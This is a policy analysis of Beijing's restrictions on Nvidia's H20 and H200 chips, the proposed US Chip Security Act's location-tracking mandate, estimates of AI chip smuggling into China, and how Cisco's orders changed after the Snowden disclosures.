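Chinese officials were discouraging H20 purchases before the Chip Security Act existed. In September 2024 Bloomberg reported that regulators had issued guidance steering AI companies away from the chip. Shares in Cambricon and SMIC rose 20% on the next trading day (Meyer, *Nvidia shares fall and its Chinese rivals soar*, 2024). Companies evidently kept buying H20s, because Nvidia lost $2.5 billion in sales in the quarter of the April 2025 US ban and wrote down $4.5 billion on unsold chips (Quartz, *China questions Nvidia over fears of security risks with its H20 chip*).

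The tracking bill reached Congress in May 2025, during the US ban, when Beijing had no legal H20 sales to refuse. The Trump administration lifted the ban in mid-July, and the next two weeks gave Chinese officials several possible reasons to object:

- On 15 July Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that China was getting only Nvidia's fourth-best chip. The aim, he said, was to "sell the Chinese enough that their developers get addicted to the American technology stack", as quoted in Engadget's *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips*.
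- China's Ministry of State Security warned the public that foreign chips might contain backdoors. Schneider and Zhang, in *H20 Hate From Official China*, date the warning to 15 July, while Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) dates it to 21 July.
- The White House published an AI Action Plan that told officials to explore location verification for advanced chips.
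- American and Chinese negotiators met for trade talks in Stockholm, a few days before the summons, as Chen noted in *For Nvidia* (2025).

The CAC summoned Nvidia on 31 July. The CAC wrote in its statement that US lawmakers had called for tracking and location features on advanced chips sold abroad. It added that American AI experts had revealed Nvidia's technologies for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely were "already mature", in Geopolitechs' translation. It did not name the lawmakers or the experts. It told Nvidia to explain the risks of "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20 and to hand over supporting material.

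A summons isn't usually a penalty under Chinese law, and any fine that followed would have been small, at most 500,000 yuan (roughly $70,000) for a company. A formal cybersecurity review was the bigger threat. The CAC had opened one into the American memory maker Micron in March 2023 and failed the company less than two months later. Geopolitechs reports that some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove Micron's products, and that many companies the ruling didn't cover also became wary of them.

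Nvidia immediately denied the accusation, telling the Associated Press that its chips had no backdoors for remote access or control, as Tang reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (2025).

Pressure against the H20 grew in August. On 10 August, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV said the chip was not environmentally friendly, advanced or safe, and that consumers could choose not to buy it, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia H20 chips 'unsafe for China', says Chinese state media* (2025). Two days later, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) described official notices discouraging companies from using the chip, most strongly for government and national security work.

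The Financial Times, as cited by Engadget, reported more direct orders. The CAC had told companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba to stop ordering H20s until it finished a national security review. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, had asked companies not to buy any Nvidia chips. Nvidia stopped production, and about 700,000 chips meant for China sat idle, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban*. Nvidia put H20 sales at only about $50 million on its third-quarter earnings call, according to Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot?* (2025).

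### The H200's slow entry into China

President Trump's permission for the H200 in December 2025 came with more conditions than the 25% payment and the cap on quantity. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), exports could not reduce the supply available to American customers, Chinese buyers had to follow compliance and screening procedures, and a third party in the United States had to test the chips' performance and security. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that each chip would therefore travel from TSMC to the United States for inspection and then on to China. This route gave any Chinese official who feared American tampering good reason to worry.

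Chinese companies still wanted the H200. They ordered more than two million at about $27,000 each, when Nvidia had 700,000 in stock, according to sources quoted in a Reuters report in The Business Times. Officials in Beijing held emergency meetings in December and considered making companies buy Chinese chips in a set ratio to H200s, according to a Reuters report in Business Standard, *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025).

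The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026) describes a week of conflicting signals from Chinese officials in January. Officials first told companies to pause their orders. Bloomberg then reported that Beijing would soon let companies buy H200s for commercial use, but bar them from the military, government agencies, critical infrastructure and state-owned enterprises because of security concerns. A few days later, the customs authorities told their agents that H200s could not enter China. On 13 January, officials called in technology companies and told them not to buy the chip unless necessary. One of Reuters' sources called this "basically a ban for now", although officials were discussing exemptions for universities and research.

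The ban held for about half a year. In May Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, said the company had not yet earned anything from the H200 in China. Then on 8 July The Information reported that Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek would be allowed to buy limited numbers of the chip. The total might be less than 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). That would be under a tenth of what companies had ordered. Buyers had to explain why they needed Nvidia's product and not a Chinese one. A source confirmed the plan to the South China Morning Post, according to Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026).

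By 19 August ByteDance and Tencent had each received 10,000 H200s, according to the Financial Times (cited in Moon, *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips*, 2026). Each company's US licence was understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside mainland China (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). In November Reuters reported that several large internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each and that about 600,000 more were being held in Hong Kong pending Beijing's approval (CNA, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*).

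On 17 November Kress, by then also interim chief executive, said Nvidia was "no longer shipping" licensed chips of the H200's Hopper generation to China, but gave no reason. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told TechCrunch that China had largely refused to take delivery before then, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Beijing's refusal may not have been Nvidia's only reason, since Washington had announced its remote-access rule the day before Kress's statement and Jensen Huang had resigned five days earlier.

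### How much of this is on the record

The summons, Nvidia's denial, Lutnick's interview and the US export conditions are public. Unnamed sources reported the orders to stop buying H20s, the customs instruction, the planned exclusion of state bodies, the July approvals, the August deliveries and the stockpile in Hong Kong.

Nvidia's accounts support the broad outline. H20 sales almost disappeared after August 2025, and Nvidia had earned nothing from the H200 in China by May 2026. In the quarter that ended on 25 October, after the reported easing, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips to Chinese customers. If these were all H200s at $27,000 each, Nvidia sold about 89,000 of them, which is consistent with several companies getting roughly 10,000 each. If there really are 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, they would be worth about $16 billion at that price, so Nvidia can't have counted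 most of them as sales that quarter.

The reports about motives have no such support. Reuters' sources said the Chinese authorities gave no reasons for the January instructions. The claim that Lutnick's remark offended senior officials comes from anonymous sources who spoke to the Financial Times.

### Whether the H20 could be tracked or shut down

No public evidence shows that the H20 had a hidden tracker or a kill switch. The CAC wrote that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were mature, but it didn't quite claim that the H20 contained them. Xinhua's official English report, *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), keeps to that wording, but Caixin Global's *CX Briefing* (2025) describes the technologies as built into the chip.

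The worry about tracking had some technical basis. Transformer reported that researchers had already demonstrated the delay-based location check on the H100, which belongs to the same Hopper generation as the H20. A willing owner could probably have used the same method to prove an H20's identity and rough location. But a hidden tracker would have to work without the owner's help, and a data centre in Shenzhen could stop this check by refusing to run the software or by blocking the connection to the landmark server.

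There is even less evidence for remote shutdown. According to Schneider and Zhang's summary, the CCTV-affiliated account suggested that Nvidia could have set the chip to turn off under certain physical conditions, altered the firmware that starts it, or hidden vulnerabilities in updates to its CUDA software. Someone could put a backdoor into almost any complex chip in these ways, so the claims aren't evidence that Nvidia did. Nvidia's denial isn't proof that the chip has no backdoor, since the company had billions of dollars at stake.

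On 13 August 2025 Reuters reported, again from unnamed sources, that US officials had secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of high-end chips. The report gave Chinese officials a reason to distrust the American government, but it didn't support the accusation against the H20. The US officials were looking for chips being shipped to China illegally, whereas Nvidia was selling the H20 there with Washington's permission. A device added to a shipment is also different from a function that Nvidia designs into a chip.

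### Four explanations

Journalists and analysts have attributed Beijing's behaviour to fear of tracking, a desire to protect Chinese chipmakers, bargaining with Washington, and anger at Lutnick. Beijing may have had all four motives, but it would have acted differently depending on which was the main one.

| Main motive | What Beijing would probably have done |
|---|---|
| Fear of tracking | Acted after the tracking bill appeared, become stricter as the bill advanced, and admitted chips only once it was satisfied that they were safe |
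| Protection of Chinese chipmakers | Acted with or without a tracking bill, blocked chips that Chinese companies could replace, and admitted those they couldn't |
| Bargaining with Washington | Refused chips while it wanted something from the United States and admitted them after getting it |
| Anger at Lutnick's remark | Acted after 15 July 2025 and relented as the quarrel faded |

We can't use the events of July 2025 to choose between these explanations, because the end of the US ban, Lutnick's interview, the AI Action Plan and the trade talks all fell within about two weeks. The September 2024 guidance and China's treatment of the H200 are more useful evidence.

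### Lutnick's remark and the trade talks

Lutnick's insulting remark about the H20 probably hastened China's block on the chip. The CAC issued informal guidance to companies within a week of the remark, according to Notebookcheck, which relayed a Financial Times report. But officials had already advised against the H20 ten months earlier, and the insult probably doesn't explain why customs agents turned away a different chip the following January. A source close to the regulators said only that the remark gave them "one more reason" to push Chinese chips, according to Fudzilla.

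Chinese officials could also object to the substance of Lutnick's remark, even if they did not find it insulting. He said openly that Washington wanted to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Geopolitechs notes that he and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had also argued publicly that H20 sales could curb Huawei's growth in China. Anyone in Beijing who wanted Huawei to succeed could take that as a reason to refuse the chip.

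Some of the events fit the idea that China was bargaining. Schneider and Zhang suggest that Chinese diplomats could use the security warnings to argue that the H20's return was no favour to China, and so avoid offering anything in exchange. China's commerce ministry did deny having asked for the chip. After Beijing refused the H20, Washington offered the better H200, as China would have hoped if it was bargaining.

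But Beijing then blocked the H200 as well. It may have been holding out for Blackwell chips, memory or chipmaking equipment. That would make the bargaining theory very hard to test, because any refusal could be a negotiating tactic and any purchase could be the result of a deal. The theory would be stronger if there were a known American concession just before Beijing eased its restrictions in July 2026. The Information's sources said soaring demand for AI chips had helped persuade Beijing to ease them.

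### Why fear of tracking wasn't decisive

Beijing loosened its restrictions while the tracking bill was advancing in Congress. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act unanimously in March 2026, and on 28 June its sponsor filed it as an amendment to the defence bill. News of the H200 approvals came ten days later. If tracking had been Beijing's main concern, it should have become more reluctant to admit the chips during those months.

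Two explanations could reconcile the easing with a serious fear of tracking, but each has a weakness. Beijing may have wanted to buy chips before a location requirement took effect, though a government in a hurry to do that would not have left hundreds of thousands of H200s in Hong Kong. The bill had also become milder and now allowed audits in place of signals from the chip. That might reassure someone worried about what Congress would require, but not someone who believed Nvidia's chips already had secret functions.

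A better reply is that the fear was real but Chinese companies' need for chips outweighed it. Beijing might accept some risk of a remote shutdown for 10,000 chips at ByteDance but not for a million. The events don't rule this out, and The Straits Times reports that Beijing did cite cybersecurity as well as the interests of domestic chipmakers. On this view, though, tracking was one drawback among several, and officials accepted it when they needed the chips badly enough.

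The rule that most of each company's H200s must stay outside the mainland is also hard to explain by a fear of shutdown, since an American kill switch would work just as well on a chip in Malaysia. The rule makes more sense if Beijing wanted data centres in China to use Chinese chips, though a fear of spying on networks inside China could also explain it.

Chinese companies showed little sign of fear and were trying to buy Nvidia's chips even as the government kept them out. By late October, a seller in mainland China was asking more than six million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, three times the price a year earlier, according to CNA. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had reportedly ordered more than three million of a less powerful Nvidia card, the RTX Pro 5500, with a combined list price of over $35 billion.

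### How well protection fits

Protecting Chinese chipmakers explains more of Beijing's actions than the other motives do. It accounts for the 2024 guidance, the proposal to tie H200 purchases to purchases of Chinese chips, and the demand that buyers explain why a domestic chip wouldn't do. According to The Information, officials wanted companies to use H200s for training models and to favour Chinese processors for the easier job of running them. By January 2026, according to a Reuters report cited by The Decoder, China also required companies building chip factories there to get at least half their equipment from Chinese suppliers, a rule that American plans to track AI chips can't explain.

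Protection also explains why Beijing blocked the H20 almost completely but let in some H200s. Huawei's Ascend 910C has nearly five times the peak speed of an H20, so companies could replace H20s with Chinese chips for at least some work. They had no good replacement for the H200 in training. In August 2025 Schneider and Zhang predicted that Beijing would relax its stance on Nvidia's chips if training on Huawei's made Chinese AI companies fall behind. Eleven months later, the analysts Feng quotes described the H200 approvals as a way to "temporarily ease the frontier training bottleneck" while Chinese chipmakers improved their products.

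The size of the approvals also fits this explanation. The two million H200s that Chinese companies ordered would have supplied more than twice the computing power that Epoch AI expects from Huawei's production in 2026. The reported ceiling of 200,000 would supply less than a quarter of what it expects from Huawei. With that limit, Beijing could relieve some of the shortage without letting Nvidia take over the market again.

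Huawei doesn't obviously need protection, since it already sells every chip it makes and probably can't make more without more memory. But officials may have been thinking further ahead. If ByteDance could buy all the H200s it wanted, it would have little reason to adapt its software to Huawei's chips, and investors in Chinese memory factories would be less sure of future customers. Two million H200s might also have left some Chinese chips unsold.

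### Where distrust does matter

The aim of protecting Chinese chipmakers explains less well why Beijing reportedly planned to let private companies, but not the military, government agencies, critical infrastructure or state-owned enterprises, buy H200s. If officials cared only about Huawei's sales, they would have little reason to make this distinction, because an order from ByteDance helps Huawei as much as an equally large order from a ministry.

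The same division appears elsewhere. The August 2025 notices were strongest about government and security work, whether by state enterprises or private companies. The Ministry of State Security recommended domestic chips and operating systems for "key confidential positions". The ruling against Micron applied to operators of critical infrastructure. A remote shutdown or leak would do the most damage in these areas, so distrust of American technology probably does affect purchases there.

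The evidence is limited because Bloomberg's report of the planned exclusion relied on unnamed sources, and Beijing restricted private buyers too within days. The state could also be reserving the customers it controls most directly for Chinese suppliers. The exclusion is also incomplete, at least if public institutions are defined broadly. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) mentions a university tender in October 2026 for two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each.

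This distrust also predates the Chip Security Act. In 2019, the Communist Party ordered government agencies and many state-owned companies to replace foreign technology, so Nvidia had few of these customers left to lose. The bill gave the CAC something specific to cite publicly when it questioned the H20, but the private companies that made up most of Nvidia's Chinese market kept trying to buy its chips.

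## What a security mandate adds to the pressure of existing controls

Beijing's treatment of the H20 and H200 had more to do with protecting Chinese chipmakers than with tracking, but the Chip Security Act could bring those chipmakers extra orders in other ways. An order counts as an effect of the Act only if a chipmaker such as Huawei would not have won it under the measures already in force. Those measures include the chip bans, the November 2026 rules on licences and remote access, and Nvidia's own requirement that foreign neoclouds use Fleet Intelligence.

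### Which sales the Act would cover

A Chinese company can't refuse a chip because of its tracker if US law already forbids the sale. The US bars Blackwell chips from China, and the AI Overwatch Act would keep them out for at least 18 months. Commerce would have up to a year to impose the security requirement. If both bills became law at the same time, Chinese companies could buy nothing better than H200-class chips for at least the requirement's first six months.

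Nvidia has stopped shipping H200s to China too. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the company has told investors to expect no revenue from the country. Unless that changes, the Act would affect almost no lawful Chinese purchases. Even if sales resumed, Commerce would learn little from a location check on a chip licensed for Shenzhen, since the chip is allowed to be in China. The H20, the subject of Beijing's public accusations, might never have needed a mandated tracker, because Nvidia designed it to fall below the performance limits that determine which chips the Act covers.

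Most of the affected sales would be in other countries. The committee's March 2026 text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), applies to chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. It would cover a Malaysian company that resold its chips to a neighbour, but apparently not chips that were already abroad and stayed with their owner.

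### Where extra Chinese orders could come from

Some Chinese companies that could lawfully buy American chips might refuse ones with trackers. Buyers in third countries might also refuse them if they distrusted the trackers enough and a Chinese supplier could fill their orders.

The Act could also increase orders for Chinese chips by working as intended. If location checks stopped smuggled chips from reaching China, their would-be users would have to buy Chinese chips, rent computing power abroad or do without. Renting used to be easy. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calculated that even a modest share of American cloud capacity could be adding over 60% to China's AI computing power. The remote-access rule has since made large clusters harder to rent, so a company that lost its supply of smuggled chips today would be more likely to buy from Huawei.

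The numbers in the following example are invented. In a year without the Act, American companies lawfully sell 400,000 AI chips to China, smugglers bring in another 200,000, and buyers in third countries take 1,000,000. With the Act:

- Chinese buyers refuse 10% of the lawful chips, which is 40,000.
- Tracking stops half of the smuggled chips, which is 100,000.
- American companies lose 1% of their third-country sales, which is 10,000.

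If each of these chips becomes an order for one Chinese chip, Chinese suppliers get 150,000 extra orders. But if they can find enough memory for only 30,000 more chips, China's output rises by 30,000. The table changes one or two inputs at a time.

| | Lawful Chinese buyers | Users of smuggled chips | Third-country buyers | Extra orders | Extra Chinese chips made |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 40,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 150,000 | 30,000 |
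| Chinese buyers refuse half of lawful chips | 200,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 310,000 | 30,000 |
| No lawful sales to China | 0 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 110,000 | 30,000 |
| 10% of third-country sales lost | 40,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 240,000 | 30,000 |
| No lawful sales, and tracking stops only 5% of smuggling | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Memory for 200,000 more chips | 40,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 150,000 | 150,000 |

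In four of the six cases, the supply of memory limits how many extra chips China makes. While memory is this scarce, China's output is the same whether Chinese buyers refuse a tenth of tracked chips or half of them. Unfilled orders can still hurt Washington's interests by raising prices and making investors more willing to fund memory factories.

Assuming that every lost American chip becomes a Chinese order overstates the extra demand. If only 40% of the smuggled chips that were stopped led to Chinese orders, while the other users rented chips abroad or gave up, there would be 90,000 extra orders in the starting case. That is still three times as many chips as the available memory allows.

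Existing measures would also reduce the Act's added effect. If licences and Fleet Intelligence already stopped half of the 200,000 smuggled chips, a tracker that caught half of the rest would add 50,000 orders, rather than the 100,000 it would add if they had stopped none.

Verification might also let American companies sell more chips. Suppose officials approved the sale of another 100,000 chips to third countries because they could check where the chips went, and a tenth of those sales would otherwise have gone to Huawei. Chinese suppliers would lose 10,000 sales, as many as they gained from distrust in third countries. American companies would gain ten times as many sales there as they lost to distrust. But the Act does not require Commerce to approve those sales.

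### How many chips smugglers take to China

The example depends heavily on smuggling, which nobody can count directly. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund cites a figure of 140,000 chips for 2024, which comes from Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist at CNAS. According to CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025), they searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for export-controlled chips. Where sellers gave their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips for server listings and 400 for card listings. This implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, though Grunewald and Fist called the data patchy and probably unreliable. They combined it with other public reports in a probabilistic model, which gave a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips.

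Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most thorough estimate of chip smuggling into China. It estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 (with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million), about a third of China's AI computing power. For 2025 alone, the median estimate is 280,000 chips, with the computing power of 480,000 H100s.

Epoch AI combined two separate estimates of how many chips were smuggled into China. For the first, it started from known cases of chips leaving the legal supply chain, lowered the total for allegations that might be false and chips that might not have reached China, then raised it for undiscovered smuggling. The median was 530,000 H100-equivalents. For the second, it multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by the number of chips each seemed to handle, which gave a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents.

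The estimate of total smuggling depends most on how much goes undiscovered. If the equivalent of 150,000 H100s reached China in the known cases, and those cases were a quarter of all smuggling, the total would be 600,000. It would be 1.5 million if they were a tenth, and about 190,000 if they were four fifths. Epoch AI's central guess of about a quarter draws on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not resemble chip smuggling much.

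Other estimates are close to Epoch AI's, but the agreement is only weak confirmation. Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, starting from the CNAS figure for 2024. Epoch AI also took its assumptions about sellers largely from CNAS. If CNAS misjudged the size of the black market, all three estimates are probably wrong in the same direction.

The public allegations of chip diversion to China listed by Epoch AI add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of what China had bought legally or made itself. In October 2026 Nvidia called the known diversion "a drop in the ocean" beside China's existing capacity, according to Infobae. That description would be fair only if most of the allegations were false.

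### The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases

Two cases account for nearly nine tenths of the computing power on that list, so it matters what anyone has proved about them.

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to break export control laws, smuggling, and conspiring to defraud the United States. They were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, of its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor. Prosecutors allege they sold $2.5 billion of servers to a Southeast Asian firm, called "Company-1" in court papers, intending the servers for China, according to Business Standard's *US charges Super Micro co-founder with smuggling AI chips to China*. The indictment doesn't name Super Micro, and the company says it is cooperating.

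*Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that Sun had pleaded guilty and that Liaw denied the charges. Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. Taiwan has indicted nine more people, reportedly including a senior Nvidia manager, for allegedly helping to forge documents that hid server exports to China (*Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China*, Slashdot, 2026).

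The $2.5 billion is the value of all the servers Company-1 bought, some of which may not have reached China. Prosecutors allege that most did, but Epoch AI notes that the indictment gives a specific figure only for April and May 2025, when $510 million of servers arrived there. Epoch AI therefore assumed that between half and all of the servers reached China.

Megaspeed, a Singapore neocloud, is under criminal investigation, but US authorities have announced no charges against it. Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) summarizes a 16 November joint statement by the Commerce and Justice Departments. Commerce began investigating in 2024. In June 2025 its agents and Singaporean officials inspected the company, and the Justice Department later took the lead. Singapore's police have also been investigating since December 2025, according to UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected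 Nvidia chip smuggling to China*. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

The suspicion rests partly on a gap of about 50,000 processors. Epoch AI quotes press reports that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia found about 86,000 at its sites. The rest could be in China, in storage, or at sites that Nvidia didn't visit. Nvidia said in December 2025 that an internal review had found no evidence of diversion. A year later, Jensen Huang told senators that Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 after inspections left the impression that "they did not want us to look at some of the boxes", though he still believed that Megaspeed hadn't diverted chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

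Nvidia's decision may not have cut the company off. *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* (Tom's Hardware) cites a New York Times report that a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for another eight months. Nvidia has argued that it had Commerce's permission.

### How much smuggling a mandate would stop

An audit failed to catch the alleged Super Micro scheme. Prosecutors say that the defendants filled a rented warehouse with non-working copies of servers while the real ones were on their way to China. Surveillance cameras recorded people using hair dryers to move labels and serial-number stickers. Sun sent in photographs of the copies while one auditor was elsewhere, at entertainment that Company-1 had paid for, according to *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion* (Scannell, 2026).

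A signed reply to a landmark server would have been much harder to fake, because a dummy server has no chip with the secret key. But the Act would let Commerce accept audits instead. Rehman points out that the committee's text specifies "periodic" inspections, which needn't be random or unannounced. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that inspectors test that machines work and check the credentials of the people who show them around. If Commerce settled for scheduled visits without such precautions, the Act could stop only about 5% of smuggling, as in the example.

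Location checks wouldn't stop everything either. *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommends checks based on signal delay, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. It says the checks are likely to generate leads and raise smugglers' costs, but that their serious limitations have had too little attention.

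A chip has usually already been diverted by the time it fails to reply, so the main benefit is blocking the next order. If a shell company diverts 5,000 chips a month and officials take three months to notice and cut it off, it obtains 15,000 chips. Cutting it off prevents the diversion of another 45,000 over the rest of the year, unless the smugglers open another shell company.

Smugglers might also rush to buy chips during the year Commerce would have to write its rule. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences for chip exports to Southeast Asia from mid-May. Liaw allegedly wrote to an executive at Company-1, "We need to speed these up before May 13!" Business Standard reports that about a fifth of the scheme's shipments, by value, took place in the few weeks before that date. Smugglers who expected trackers in late 2027 would have the same reason to buy early,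 and trackers cannot recover chips that are already in China.

### When a working tracker helps Huawei

In the example's starting case, tracking adds 100,000 orders for Chinese chips by stopping smuggling and only 50,000 because buyers distrust tracked chips. This result complicates the arguments on both sides of the debate.

Critics of the Act usually say that it is ineffective and that it helps Huawei. If it doesn't stop smuggling, Huawei won't gain the buyers who now use smuggled chips, who would be the largest source of extra orders, and can benefit only from distrust of U.S. chips. If it does stop smuggling, the critics' argument implies that Washington should tolerate smuggling because it takes customers from Huawei. Jensen Huang's case for selling to China has a similar implication, since developers with smuggled Nvidia chips also write software for CUDA, though neither he nor Nvidia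 argues for tolerating smuggling. If diversion is negligible, as Nvidia said, stopping it can do little for Chinese chipmakers.

A tracker that stopped smuggling would make Huawei's chips more attractive. Epoch AI's figures for smuggling during the 2025 H20 ban imply a price of roughly $42,000 a chip. At that price, stopping 100,000 chips would leave about $4 billion with buyers who still wanted computing power. Some of that money would go to Chinese suppliers, who could charge more even if they could not supply more chips.

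But supporters can also point out that China would have much less computing power, even with a larger domestic chip industry. With the mix of chips that Epoch AI estimates for 2025, the 100,000 smuggled chips would have the power of about 170,000 H100s, while the 30,000 extra Chinese chips that the memory supply allowed would match only 15,000 to 24,000 H100s. That result should appeal to someone who worries mainly about what Chinese companies can train in the next two years. It might not appeal to someone more worried about Huawei in 2032, particularly if the extra money helped to end the memory shortage.

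### What a bill can do before it becomes law

A bill can also influence China without passing. The Cyberspace Administration cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking when it summoned Nvidia in July 2025, almost three months after the bill was introduced. In September, Transformer wrote that the legislation appeared to have fuelled the Chinese authorities' concerns.

Chinese officials also react to other bills. On 25 April 2026, three days after the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Match Act and related measures, China's commerce ministry promised to protect Chinese companies if the bills became law. It didn't say how, according to The Straits Times' *China says US export bills risk disrupting chip supply chains*. The reports of its statement don't mention the Chip Security Act.

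The ministry responded to the pending bill by accusing Washington of overstretching the concept of national security and abusing export controls (Global Times' *China to closely follow progress of relevant legislation, carefully assess its impact*). In November, the foreign ministry used almost the same words about the remote-access rule, which was already final (Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*). Official statements are a poor guide to what Chinese leaders privately fear, but if a pending bill and a final rule draw the same complaint, one more measure probably adds little to it.

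Chinese distrust also persists after American concessions. ETO's *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, a study of the Chinese debate over the H200, describes a worry that Washington could interrupt supplies again even after approving them. Abandoning the Chip Security Act wouldn't remove that worry, so it would restore little of whatever Chinese trust the bill has already destroyed. Passing it might add some distrust by confirming that Congress meant what it proposed.

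In the example, such a signal would matter more for the memory limit than for this year's orders, most of which Chinese suppliers couldn't fill anyway. If fear of later American demands persuaded Beijing or private investors to pay for another memory production line, and the limit rose from 30,000 extra chips to 60,000, China's additional output would double even with no new customers. That kind of fear led YMTC engineers to begin replacing American technology in 2019. But officials in Beijing have had stronger reasons than a location check to build memory factories since Washington restricted HBM sales in December 2024, so the bill would probably account for only a small share of any such investment.

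## How foreign buyers reacted to distrusted US technology in the past

The Chip Security Act has not yet become law, so evidence of how foreign buyers would react to it must come partly from other American products. Cisco, the largest maker of networking equipment, lost many orders in China after 2013, when Edward Snowden disclosed American spying. American satellite makers lost customers to Europe after Congress tightened export rules in 1999. Almost nobody wanted the encryption chip that the US government promoted in 1993. Distrust clearly explains why that chip failed, but it explains much less of Cisco's and the satellite makers' losses.

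### What Snowden's documents alleged

Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists a large collection of the agency's secret documents. Some of the first articles, in June 2013, described PRISM, a programme that collected data from American internet companies. Allegations about networking equipment came later. In December 2013 the German magazine Der Spiegel described an NSA catalogue of tools for breaking into products, including firewalls made by the American companies Cisco and Juniper and by Huawei.

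In May 2014 the journalist Glenn Greenwald published an NSA document from 2010 in his book *No Place to Hide*. It described how staff intercepted routers and servers on their way to targets abroad, installed "beacon implants", resealed the boxes and sent them on. A photograph showed people opening a Cisco box. John Chambers, Cisco's chief executive, wrote to President Obama asking for limits on such operations.

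Neither account showed that Cisco had helped the NSA or built a backdoor into its equipment. A foreign customer could believe Cisco's denial and still worry, because the NSA intercepted the equipment after it left the company. Buying from Huawei did not guarantee protection from the NSA either. Huawei's firewalls were in the same catalogue, and in March 2014 the New York Times and Der Spiegel reported that the NSA had broken into Huawei's own network.

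### Cisco's orders, quarter by quarter

Cisco told investors every quarter how its orders had changed from a year earlier. Cisco's *Q1 2014 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2013) covers the quarter that ended in October 2013, the first full quarter after the disclosures. The July 2013 figures, for the quarter in which the disclosures began, come from Wolf Street's *NSA Spying Crushes US Tech Companies in Emerging Markets* (2013), a blog post that quotes Cisco's previous call.

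| Quarter ending | China | Brazil | Russia | India | Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2013 | −6% | 0% | Not given | +19% | Not given |
| October 2013 | −18% | −25% | −30% | −18% | −18% |
| January 2014 | −8% | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| April 2014 | −8% | −27% | −28% | −1% | −3% |
| July 2014 | −23% | −13% | −30% | +18% | Not given |
| October 2014 | −33% | Not given | Not given | +6% | Not given |
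| January 2015 | Double-digit fall | Not given | Not given | +11% | +21% |

Each figure is a change from a year earlier, so the declines compound. Chinese orders fell 18% in the quarter to October 2013 and another 33% in the same quarter of 2014, which left them about 45% below their level two years before.

In November 2013, an analyst asked Cisco's chief executive, John Chambers, whether the NSA affair was hurting sales. Chambers said it was having an impact in China but that its effect across emerging markets was "fairly nominal". Rob Lloyd, Cisco's head of sales, added that it was making customers pause and rethink decisions. Cisco had an obvious reason to play down the problem, but other evidence from that quarter supports Chambers. Chinese orders fell exactly as much as orders in India and Mexico, and less than those in Brazil and Russia. Currencies in India and Brazil had also dropped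 sharply that summer, which made dollar-priced equipment more expensive.

Anger at the NSA did not reliably predict which countries stopped buying US technology. In October 2013, German media reported that the agency had monitored Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone, causing a political crisis in Germany. But Cisco's German orders rose 5% in the quarter to April 2014, according to Cisco's *Q3 2014 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2014), and 16% in the next quarter. In early 2015, The Register (2015) reported a rise of 12%. Mexico had also learned that the NSA had spied on its president, and its Cisco orders recovered within about a year.

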